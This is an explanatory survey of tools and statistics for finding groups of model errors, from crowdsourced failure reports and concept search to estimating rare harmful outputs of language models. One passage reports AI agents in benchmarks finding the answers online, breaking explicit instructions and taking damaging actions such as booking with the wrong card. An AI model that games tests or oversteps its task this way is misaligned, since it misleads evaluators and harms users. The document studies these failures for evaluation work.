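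Tools could also show how uncertain an error rate is. Hullman and Gelman argue in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference* (2021) that people already compare what they see with some expectation, and that software should help them make this comparison explicit. Sarma and colleagues found that showing uncertainty can lead to fewer false discoveries than not correcting for multiple comparisons. Asking people to state their expectations may also help, judging by the title of *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023).

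For a group with four errors in 20 items, a tool could display a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 44%, so the user could see that the true error rate might be close to the average of 5%. But the interval just excludes 5%, so someone who had looked through 1,000 groups might still take it as proof that the group's error rate is above average. They would still need to check the group on a fresh sample. Zhang and colleagues also point out that statistics may not reveal a failure when the dataset contains too few examples of it.

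## What practitioners' case studies and interviews add

Case studies look at how professionals come to name a group of errors at work, while tests on fresh data can show whether the named group is real. Researchers give a few experts a tool loaded with a familiar kind of model or dataset and record what they do and say. Most of these studies have no comparison group and no list of the model's true failures, so they can show that a tool led someone to a real fault, but not how often it would do so or whether the person would have found the fault anyway by scrolling through the errors.

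The tools differ most in where their concepts come from, and this limits which failures a person can find with them.

### Concepts from people's complaints

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera and colleagues present Deblinder, which starts from ordinary people's written descriptions of a model's mistakes. They tried it on a model that detects whether a person in a portrait is wearing glasses and is over 99% accurate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each looked at three images the detector had got wrong and wrote why they thought it had failed. Each worker earned $1 and took about five minutes, so the 163 reports cost roughly $54 and took about four and a half hours of work.

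Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and places them on a map, where phrases with similar meanings lie close together and common ones appear larger. A developer clicks on a phrase to read the reports behind it, collects those that seem related and names a hypothesis.

Ten people, eight of them doctoral candidates, used the map. All had at least three years' experience in machine learning. Seven suggested that the detector fails on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five that it fails on dark or tinted lenses, and four that it fails when the eyes are hidden. They all read the same reports, so their agreement mainly shows that the map brings out the most common complaints. Because every report is about an error, we can't tell from them whether the detector misses clear frames more often than other frames.

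Deblinder therefore offers two tests. The developer can search the photo site Flickr for more people with clear frames and see how often the detector is right. The developer can also edit an image to test whether the clear frames cause the errors. If the people in the missed photos also wear their glasses low on the face, the position of the glasses may be the cause instead. Darkening the frames and running the detector again would help separate the two explanations.

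Cabrera and colleagues also checked whether the hypotheses could help repair the detector. They retrained it on random portraits plus 673 new images based on the hypotheses, many showing clear glasses or covered faces. For comparison, they retrained it on the same portraits plus 644 ordinary images of people with and without glasses. The images based on the hypotheses gave a better F1 score at almost every training set size, though the benefit shrank as the set grew. This is better evidence than the participants' agreement, but the experiment tested the most common hypotheses together, so one of them could account for the whole gain.

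In a second trial, people described a captioning model's errors. They often mentioned "frisbee" because the model captioned many standing dogs as holding one, whether or not they were.

Such reports are useful mainly because the users of a deployed system may run into failures that the developer's dataset doesn't contain. The study didn't test this, because the workers saw only errors that the researchers already had. The method also requires people who can recognise mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the method would suit pictures of pedestrians but generally not financial data.

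### Concepts from words in the text

*iSEA* (2022) describes a tool that searches a text classifier's errors for telling words and then lets the user edit the results. It works in four steps:

1. It trains a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, to predict which documents the classifier gets wrong, and keeps only the words and short phrases that the trees use.
2. It measures the classifier's error rate on documents containing each word, or a combination of words.
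3. It keeps the groups that have an above-average error rate and make up at least 5% of the data.
4. It reports how likely the difference would be by chance, with a 95% interval for the error rate.

The 5% limit keeps out tiny, unreliable groups, but it also hides rare failures. The food blogger's 200 catering pages were 2% of his 10,000 pages, so a rule that matched only those pages would never appear in the list. He could still type in his own word list as a concept and see the error rate on the pages that match it. The significance tests also overstate the evidence for a group, because the first step picks the words using the same errors that the tests use.

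An imagined case with a real model illustrates how one word can lead a developer to a group of errors with several causes. The developer has trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on government texts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It is 80% accurate on those texts but 72% accurate on travel texts, where "island" tops the list of error-prone words. Only 15 training examples contain the word, so unfamiliar vocabulary looks like the cause. But when the developer reads the errors, one depends on knowing that Milos is not in Africa, and another on connecting a "financial center" with banks. The training data contain "financial" more than 1,000 times, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain that second error.

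A second imagined case uses a public model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The word "isis" pushed its predictions towards negative, even for tweets that reported news neutrally. iSEA shows this with SHAP values, which estimate how much each word raised or lowered a class's score.

Three research engineers who specialise in language then used the tool on the same kind of tweets for 45 minutes each. They spent most of their time reading individual tweets. Two built concepts from words they had seen in the automatic list, which suggests the list helped them think of things to test. Two also noticed groups in which the original labels might be wrong. One had trouble making sense of rules based on prepositions. The paper gives more detail about the failures in the researchers' own examples than about anything the engineers found.

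### Concepts from models that describe images

Photographs contain no text to search, so Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, used other models to generate text for them. They first interviewed seven engineers who build image models at a technology company. The engineers seldom tested their explanations of errors before changing the model or requesting more data, partly because collecting suitable images by hand could take an hour or two.

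VibE groups images by their CLIP embeddings. A second model captions every image, and GPT-4 summarizes each group's captions. To suggest causes of errors, VibE gives GPT-4 the captions of the ten images in a group on which the tested model did worst and the ten on which it did best. GPT-4 then lists ten concepts that are more common among the worst. Users can also search for any concept, and VibE finds matching images in the whole dataset and compares the tested model's results on them with its results overall.

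VibE ranks the ten suggestions by how well each one separates the bad images from the good. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen bad image is closer to the phrase in CLIP's embedding space than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 means the phrase is useless. With only ten images on each side, the best of ten unrelated phrases would score about 0.70 on average by chance. GPT-4 also wrote the phrases to fit these images, which raises the scores further. The ranking is therefore a guide to what to search for next, and the wider search is the better test of each phrase.

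Six engineers used VibE, two for each of three models. One examined a model that compresses and redraws faces. The group with the worst results contained people in headscarves and glasses, but most of the photographs were of one woman giving speeches. Before concluding that headscarves were the problem, the engineer searched all 19,867 faces for "headscarf, hat" and then for "glasses". The model did significantly worse on both groups. In one picture, it had redrawn a red hat as red hair.

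Another engineer studied YOLO, a model that locates objects in images, and found that it did worst on a group of 109 images, many of them showing fruit at markets. A search for "fruit in market" returned 77 of the 109, and the model did not do significantly worse than average on the rest. The labels were inconsistent, with some marking each banana separately and others marking a whole pile as one object. The model's poor results were therefore partly due to faulty labels, which Meek calls mislabelling.

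The third model draws an object from new angles after seeing one picture of it. Following a suggestion from GPT-4, an engineer searched for plant containers with holes and found 22 objects, seven of which were in a group of containers with poor results. Without those seven, the group was no longer significantly worse than average. The engineer concluded that the holes explained the errors, but this doesn't follow, because removing bad results improves any group's average and a smaller group is less likely to reach significance. The engineer's colleague, who knew the model better, blamed the angle of the input picture, after seeing the model fail on a toy car shown from below. Both explanations could be right, but the study tested neither.

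CLIP limits what such searches can find. It handles negation and numbers poorly, so a search for people "not wearing hat" may return people in hats. A search for "makeup" among the faces returned mostly women, so the model's poor performance on those images might have more to do with gender than makeup.

### Concepts from inside a language model

Concepts can also come from the tested model's internal activity. As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret as one concept.

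A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied Amplio's concepts, can split these activations into many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, describe it with two equations:

$$z=f(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

Here, $x$ is the list of activations, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is a reconstruction of $x$ from those strengths. The function $f$ typically sets negative values to zero. Training brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ while penalising or capping the number of active features, so each feature tends to respond to something specific.

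Suppose there are two activations and three features, and the features' vectors are (1, 0) for "duck", (0.6, 0.8) for "yellow" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "factory". If the features' strengths are 2, 0.5 and 0, the rebuilt activations are (2.3, 0.4), leaving out the constant $b_{dec}$. For Gemma-2-2b, a language model from 2024, the autoencoders turn 2,304 activations into 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, about 426,000 features in total.

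ConceptViz helps a user search these features. Another language model has written a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The user types a concept, and the tool ranks the layers by how many closely matching descriptions they contain. The user then picks a layer and browses its features on a map. The search compares the query with the descriptions, so it misses relevant features whose descriptions are wrong.

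The tool helps users find wrong descriptions by comparing how strongly each sample text activates a feature with how well the text fits the feature's description. In one of two demonstrations by experts, the user examined a feature described as referring to plants. One text activated it strongly but fitted the description badly, because "plant" in that text meant a factory. Users can also add a feature's vector to the model's activations while it generates text. Strengthening the plant feature made a passage about a garden mention more plants, which is evidence that the feature affects the output.

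Twelve computer science students with experience of language model research also tried the tool. They looked for the feature that best matched "negative emotions" and then explored a subject of their choice. Their average rating for each question was between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. But these ratings are opinions of the interface. Nobody in the study was looking for the language model's errors, and the fault the expert found was in a feature's description.

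A feature could still serve as a concept for finding errors. Chen and colleagues suggested that any function that scores items could act as an anchor, and a feature's activation strength is such a function. Someone would have to collect all texts that activate the feature and measure the model's error rate on them. With the plant feature, however, that group would contain texts about both gardens and factories, so if the model failed on only one of these topics, the group's error rate would understate the failure.

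### Grouping the transcripts of AI agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The record of one task, called a transcript, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, so people can't read many transcripts. Evaluators now define a concept in words and have a language model look for it in every transcript.

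The wording of a concept matters more than it did with word lists. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLooM, which finds concepts in collections of text. Where older methods return keywords such as "feminist, feminism", LLooM returns a concept such as "Criticism of Feminism", with explicit criteria for what belongs to it. A second person can use these criteria to check the grouping or apply it to new texts.

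Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, does something similar for agents. The user starts with a vague idea such as "cheating" and refines it into a detailed rubric. A language model applies the rubric to each transcript, and Docent then groups the results. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the model finds every attempt to open a file that doesn't exist, then sorts these attempts by root cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a version that keeps splitting the failures into smaller categories until a developer could act on each one.

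The best-documented use is in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers applied Docent to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, with rubrics for six kinds of behaviour, including violating instructions and taking shortcuts. In two of the benchmarks, the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Others took actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Benchmarks score such actions the same as giving no answer.

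Docent also revealed that the official code for one customer service agent included real benchmark questions among its worked examples, so the agent had seen some of the answers. The researchers had already finished evaluating that agent and had to drop its results. This is strong evidence that the method can find important problems, because anyone can confirm the leak by reading the code.

To check Docent's precision on the rubrics, the researchers read a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. Estimating how many cases Docent missed would require people to read some unflagged transcripts too.

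Reading only failed runs can also mislead people about causes. In an example from Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the user selects the failed runs and then searches them for problems with the agent's environment. In two of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* benchmarks, almost every run, including the successful ones, contained at least one failed tool call. Someone who looked only at the failed runs might wrongly blame these calls for the failures.

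*Insights Generator* (2026) describes a more carefully designed expert study. The experts received 250 transcripts, 110 of successful runs and 140 of failures, and rated findings from two systems without knowing which system produced each one. Each finding came with an estimate of how common the pattern was, a list of every affected transcript, and quotations. This format lets a reader compare successes with failures. However, the experts used a coding assistant to navigate the transcripts and check claims, so any errors it made could have affected their ratings.

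The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own transcript tool, Inspect Scout. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends comparing some of the automatic results with human judgments before using them. One person may be enough to judge whether code is valid, but questions people disagree on, such as whether an answer is harmful, may need several.

### What the experts valued and what nobody measured

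All six VibE users valued being able to search for unlabelled concepts, and five based hypotheses on the automatic summaries. The sixth preferred to look at the images directly. Similarly, the iSEA engineers spent most of their time reading tweets. The experts seem to have used the suggestions mainly to decide which items to look at.

Such approval is weak evidence that a tool works. If six randomly chosen engineers all find a tool useful, the share of all engineers who would agree could be as low as 61% (one-sided 95% bound). With three out of three, it could be as low as 37%. The participants also weren't randomly chosen, and people tend to be polite to researchers interviewing them. Four of the six VibE users later volunteered their own data and model outputs for further analysis, which may be stronger evidence than their approval.

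None of the case studies measured how many failures the experts missed. The researchers could have planted a few failures in the tested models, as Ahn and colleagues did for ESCAPE, and counted how many the experts found. Without such a count, a session that reveals one serious fault looks like a success even if the experts missed five others.

The studies also don't report how many of the experts' conclusions were false. VibE makes checking much easier, but its users tested their conclusions on the same images they had searched. The most trustworthy findings are those a person can confirm by inspection without the tool, such as faults in the data (the inconsistent fruit labels) or in the test (the leaked benchmark questions). An explanation such as "the model struggles with holes" needs to be tested on new examples.

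Time is the easiest of these to measure, and two of the engineers interviewed for VibE said they spent a lot of time picking out images by hand. One VibE user praised the tool for allowing "quick and dirty checks", but nobody timed the same task with and without it. A fair comparison would also have to count time spent on false leads, because a tool that suggests ten causes for every group gives its users more to check.

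## What happens when the relevant concepts cannot be listed

Someone testing a recipe classifier can name most kinds of page that look like recipes, but nobody can name every kind of request that people might send to a chatbot. A search through concepts can then miss a failure group. There may be too many combinations of concepts to check, or the data may contain no example of the group. The person searching may never think of the concept or see its items, and the embedding may scatter those items among unrelated ones. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

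### Too many combinations

Suppose a team lists 100 concepts, each of which an item either has or lacks. The number of groups defined by one, two or three of these concepts is

$$\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3}=100+4{,}950+161{,}700=166{,}750$$

With 1,000 concepts, the total is about 167 million. Labeling ten items per group would take 1.67 million labels for the shorter list. At ten seconds per label, one person working full time would need about 4,600 hours, or more than two years, for the shorter list and over 2,000 years for the longer one.

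These figures are too pessimistic, because one label can count toward many groups. An item with ten of the 100 concepts belongs to 175 groups: 10 defined by a single concept, 45 by a pair and 120 by a set of three. If each concept occurs in 10% of items, independently of the others, any given set of three occurs in one item in 1,000, so a random sample of 10,000 items would contain about ten examples of it. With 1,000 concepts at 1% each, getting about ten examples would take a sample of ten million items.

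Most combinations also have no examples. If 1,000 concepts each applied independently to 1% of a dataset of 4,000 items, 99.6% of the sets of three concepts would have no examples. Real concepts are not independent, so some combinations are far more common than this calculation implies, and many others never occur. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) described each five-second recording from body-worn motion sensors by its activity (one of 14), sensor tilt (one of six ranges) and level of movement (one of three). Of the 252 possible combinations, only 78 occurred in 1,533 recordings of two people.

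Many of the combinations that do occur are harmless because the extra concepts don't affect the model's performance. A classifier that handles menus well will probably also handle menus with a phone number and a blue background. A team could therefore start with single concepts and add another only where the error rate is already high. However, this could miss some failures that appear only when concepts are combined. In the experiment by Konforti and colleagues, for example, the model recognised the digit 2 but gave the wrong sum for 2 and 2.

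### Groups that the data do not contain

A group that makes up one input in 100,000 is missing from a random sample of 4,000 items with probability 0.99999^4000, or 0.96. When it is missing, no anchor or clustering algorithm can find it in that sample. A sample would need about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

A similar calculation shows how little a perfect test result can prove. If a model's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

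$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 4,000 items without an error, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.075%. A system that handles ten million inputs a day could still make 7,500 errors a day. For a group with ten labeled items and no errors among them, the exact bound is 26%, so the labeling plan in the previous section could easily miss a group on which the model fails one time in five.

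The rule applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test items. Suppose a detector finds every stop sign in 4,000 summer photographs. Its error rate on similar summer photographs is probably below 0.075%. But if 10% of stop signs in winter have snow on them and the detector misses half of those, its error rate in winter is at least 5%, about 67 times the bound. Testing on more summer photographs could lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to winter. The rule also doesn't apply to items that a person or an algorithm picked during a search, because those are not a random sample.

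### Estimating how much is missing

The Good–Turing method estimates how often kinds of input missing from a sample will turn up, even if nobody can name them. It sorts the sample into categories, counts the categories that appear exactly once, and divides that count by the number of items in the sample. If 4,000 conversations include 200 topics that appear only once, the chance that the next conversation has a new topic is about 200/4,000, or 5%. The sample nearly missed each of those 200 topics, which suggests that it missed others.

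An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate $GT$ and the true chance $M$ of a new category satisfy

$$|M-GT|\le\frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 4,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 8 percentage points, so the true chance could be anything up to 13%. This is the worst case, and the error is usually smaller. Still, with this guarantee, estimating the chance of a new topic to within one in 100,000 would take over 250 billion conversations.

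The estimate also depends on what counts as a category. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to units of text grouped by their wording. Paraphrases count as separate units, which inflates the number seen once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds. If 60 of the 200 rare topics in the example were rewordings of other topics, the estimate would fall to 3.5% or less.

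The same paper uses another estimator, Chao1, for the total number of categories. In its usual form, Chao1 adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of categories already seen, where $f_1$ is the number seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice. If the conversations cover 500 topics, 200 of them seen once and 100 seen twice, the estimated total is 500 + 200, or 700 topics. The estimate gives a team some idea of how many topics are missing, but it doesn't identify them.

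Pal and colleagues extend the approach to categories with few examples. Their blind-spot mass is the probability that an input belongs to a category with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the sample:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_n(x)<\tau]$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of category $x$, and $N_n(x)$ is its number of examples among $n$ items. The blind-spot mass at $\tau=5$ was about 95% both for finely divided categories of movement and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code.

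Pal and colleagues take the similar results as evidence of a general problem. They calculated $P(x)$ from the observed frequencies, however, which gives every unseen category a probability of zero. The 95% figure therefore measures how thinly the data cover the categories that occurred, and omits the unseen ones. Dividing the categories further can also push the figure towards 100%, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave most codes with few examples.

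A model doesn't necessarily fail on a thinly covered category. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as an average over well-covered and thinly covered categories, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a model is 90% accurate overall and 99% accurate on the well-covered 5% of inputs. Its accuracy on the other 95% must then be about 89.5%, almost the same as its overall accuracy. Models often generalise from one category to another, and finding where they don't requires labeled examples.

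Failures can also occur inside a category that looks well covered. If the food blogger's categories are "food", "travel" and "sport", the catering pages fall under "food", every page fits a category, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero.

### What a person can recall and review

Even when the data contain a failure group, someone has to notice it. In the second AnchorViz study, all but one participant needed a message to prompt a new concept. The map showed only 100 of the 11,314 messages at a time, so whether a user thought of a concept depended partly on which messages the software selected. Some participants worried that the tool would not scale to problems that require thousands of classifiers.

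People can recognise many more concepts than they can recall. Suh and colleagues report that participants in the first AnchorViz study came across recipes for cocktails and edible flowers, which few people would think to list when testing a cooking classifier. A good display can therefore help people find concepts they fail to recall, but only among the items it shows.

ESCAPE, the tool for building concepts from image segments, can fit more on the screen, but Ahn and colleagues estimate that it may slow down above 15,000 visual elements. They suggest removing some correctly classified images at random and keeping all the errors. This would make every group look worse than it is. If a user kept only a tenth of the correct images, a 5% error rate would appear as 34%, and a 10% rate as 53%. The groups would stay in the same order, but the tool would have to correct the rates before anyone used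 them.

Participants in the ESCAPE study named 26 different concepts, including colours, poses and backgrounds. They were usually right about the associations they named (precision 0.75) but missed most of the planted ones (recall 0.39). Ahn and colleagues propose adding automatic methods to find the rest.

Some participants suspected combinations, such as black fur with no person in the picture. They could not test these ideas because ESCAPE measures each concept separately. With 100 concepts, there are 166,750 groups defined by the presence of up to three concepts, and about 1.3 million if the definitions can also require concepts to be absent. A tool could still be useful if it let the user type in the one combination they suspect, without checking all the others.

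### Concepts that the embedding does not separate

Examples of a concept can be impossible to gather even when the concept is familiar and well represented in the data. Suppose 40 of 4,000 reviews are sarcastic, but the embedding mostly reflects the product under review. If sarcasm has no effect on where reviews lie in the embedding, the 100 nearest neighbours of a sarcastic review will include about one other sarcastic review on average. A user who makes an anchor from that review will see reviews of the same product and may conclude that sarcasm isn't a problem.

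A crude representation can affect the evaluation of a search as well as the search itself. When Bansal and Weld searched for varied errors in photographs of cats and dogs, they measured similarity from raw pixels. Two pictures of the same cat can differ in most of their pixels if the cat sits further to the left in one of them. Compared with a search given all the errors in advance, theirs did worse on these photographs than on any of the three text datasets. The datasets differ in other ways, so the pixels may not be the reason. But the score for variety used the same pixel similarity, so a set of errors could score well by covering different backgrounds and still miss a breed of cat. They suggest combining several representations, which would help if at least one of them separates the concept.

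Tags can lose information too. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't record whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person. Zhang and colleagues built GH-ESD to test full statements about objects. They found that its statements matched 90% of the annotated failure groups, compared with 71% for HiBug2's combinations of tags. There were 21 groups for locating objects, so these percentages apparently correspond to 19 and 15 groups. A language model judged the matches by a loose standard, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but GH-ESD's advantage makes sense for failures that depend on how objects relate.

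### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

Searching a larger pool helps with missing data. A group that makes up one image in 100,000 would have about 50,000 examples in LAION-5B, the collection of five billion images that AdaVision searches. The user still needs a description or an example to find these images, and CLIP has to place the images near that description or example. A pool from the web also doesn't show how often the group will occur when the model is used.

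Using language models to suggest concepts helps with recall, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the space of hypotheses is open-ended in real deployments and that the generated hypotheses may be incomplete. GH-ESD draws patterns from two sources, general knowledge and captions, and the two sets overlapped by only 14%. Some difference is expected because the sources have different purposes, but such a small overlap suggests that neither set is close to complete.

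A good hypothesis doesn't help if the dataset has too few examples to test it. GH-ESD produced the plausible hypothesis that detectors miss cars largely hidden by trees, but the dataset had too few such cars to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining automatic search more closely with human reasoning, for instance by drawing on specialist knowledge.

Hierarchies reduce the number of combinations a user has to check. If 1,000 narrow groups sit in a tree with ten branches at each of three levels, a user who always opens the worst branch checks 30 groups instead of 1,000. But a broad branch can hide a narrow failure. Suppose a model gets 60% of a narrow group wrong and 3% of everything else. If the group makes up 1% of its branch, the branch's error rate is 3.6%. Distinguishing that from 3% would take several thousand labels, so the user would probably open a different branch.

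Once someone has noticed a group of errors, algorithms that choose which items to have labeled, as in active slice discovery, reduce the number of labels needed to identify its members. They don't supply the first example or compensate for an embedding that mixes the group with other items.

Features from inside a language model can provide concepts that nobody thought of, but their number grows quickly. The feature browser described in the previous section remains responsive with up to a million features, according to its developers, and most of the computation goes into preparing the map. However, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to read a million feature descriptions at five seconds each, and some of the descriptions would be wrong. Also, if the model fails because it has no feature for a concept, that concept will not be on the list.

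### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers can also look for failing outputs directly, without first naming a group of inputs. Recent work on language models does this for harmful behaviour that ordinary tests are unlikely to catch. The researchers still have to define the behaviour, but they don't have to know which inputs cause it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query in different ways. A query's elicitation probability, $p$, is the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer in a test may still have a $p$ of one in a million, and a widely used model will receive many queries with higher values. The method converts each probability to a score and assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

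$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here, $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose one query in 100 has a $p$ of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line holds, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in $n$. One query in 10,000 would then have a $p$ of at least about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would have a $p$ of at least about 1.7%.

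They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two models from 2024, and on the base models behind them. Another model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest $p$ among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

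For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, because this takes little compute. The probability that the model gives any useful instructions could be different. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, so the forecast doesn't cover a kind of request that real users find but the test queries lack. The rule of three has the same restriction, although Jones and colleagues' method gets much more information from a test without failures.

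Other methods estimate the probability for a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers far more often, and sample from it. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe model's. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method can underestimate the risk if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

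Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many answers in parallel and periodically shift more of the sampling budget to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful, judging by the model's internal representations. In weighted ensemble methods generally, copies split the weight of the original, so if an unfinished answer is split into four copies, each gets a quarter of its weight. This keeps the extra copies from inflating the estimate.

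*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by splitting the event into a series of levels and multiplying the chances of passing from each level to the next. If there are eight levels and one sample in ten passes each one, the estimate is $10^{-8}$. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, since one that is too low can cause auditors to miss a real failure and one that is too high can waste their time.

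These methods can measure rare failures, but they don't identify what the failing inputs have in common. A person could read the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, look for a shared concept, and test it on new queries. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

### When failures cluster

The best reason to think concept search can work on a very large input space is that failures tend to cluster, so a user needs only one error from a group to start looking for the rest. Success therefore depends on how often errors from the group occur, and hardly at all on the number of possible concepts.

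The blogger's misclassified catering pages make up 1.2% of his dataset. A random sample of 250 pages has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are 100 possible concepts or a million. He might dismiss a single error as chance, but he can use it as an anchor and check similar pages.

The overall error rate also limits how many large failure groups there can be. The blogger's classifier gets 4.1% of pages wrong, so at most three non-overlapping groups can each account for 1.2 percentage points of that error, and at most 41 can each account for 0.1 points. Only a few dozen such groups can therefore have much effect on average accuracy, even though millions of combinations may be possible.

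Lakkaraju and colleagues based their guided search on the idea that errors cluster. They add that a system could withhold its prediction for any input in a partition with known failures, which would reduce the harm before anyone repairs the model. Bansal and Weld go further and treat each error as covering the inputs around it, so near-copies of an error add little to their score. For example, if the first error has a similarity of 0.8 to ten inputs, all with a confidence of 1, it earns 8 points. A second error with a similarity of 0.9 to the same ten inputs adds only 1 point, while an error elsewhere with a similarity of 0.8 to six other inputs adds 4.8.

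Bansal and Weld prove that finding the best possible set of errors is computationally intractable, even when all the errors are already known. But because each new error adds less to the score as the set grows, a standard result shows that repeatedly taking the error that adds most guarantees at least 63% of the maximum score. They used this search, with all the errors known in advance, as a reference. Their practical search, which had to discover the errors as it went, averaged 61% of the reference score, ranging from 48% for the photographs to 74% for the Amazon reviews.

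Bansal and Weld report that their search did better than checking the least confident predictions on all four datasets. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports the opposite on the same datasets, using the files that Bansal and Weld released. It attributes this to the coverage score, which gives a search credit for the confident predictions near any error it finds, even if those predictions are correct. The least confident predictions are more often wrong, so checking them raises the score more. A search can therefore score highly by finding errors near many inputs, without showing that the model fails on those inputs.

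Clustering helps only if the errors have a common cause that affects many inputs, the embedding keeps those inputs together, and the data contains at least one of the errors. The evidence that natural errors meet these conditions is limited. Lakkaraju and colleagues created most of the clusters in their tests by removing data. The experts who worked with Zhang and colleagues found 42 recurring groups among real errors, but that doesn't show how many of the models' errors fell outside those groups.

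Small groups are the hardest case. If a group makes up one input in 100,000 and the model fails on 60% of it, a random sample needs about 500,000 items to have a 95% chance of including one of the errors. A thousand such groups would add as much as 0.6 percentage points to the error rate, and a search of a few thousand items would probably find only a few dozen errors, each from a different group. That may be acceptable for a recipe classifier, but it is a much more serious problem if a single failure can cause great harm.
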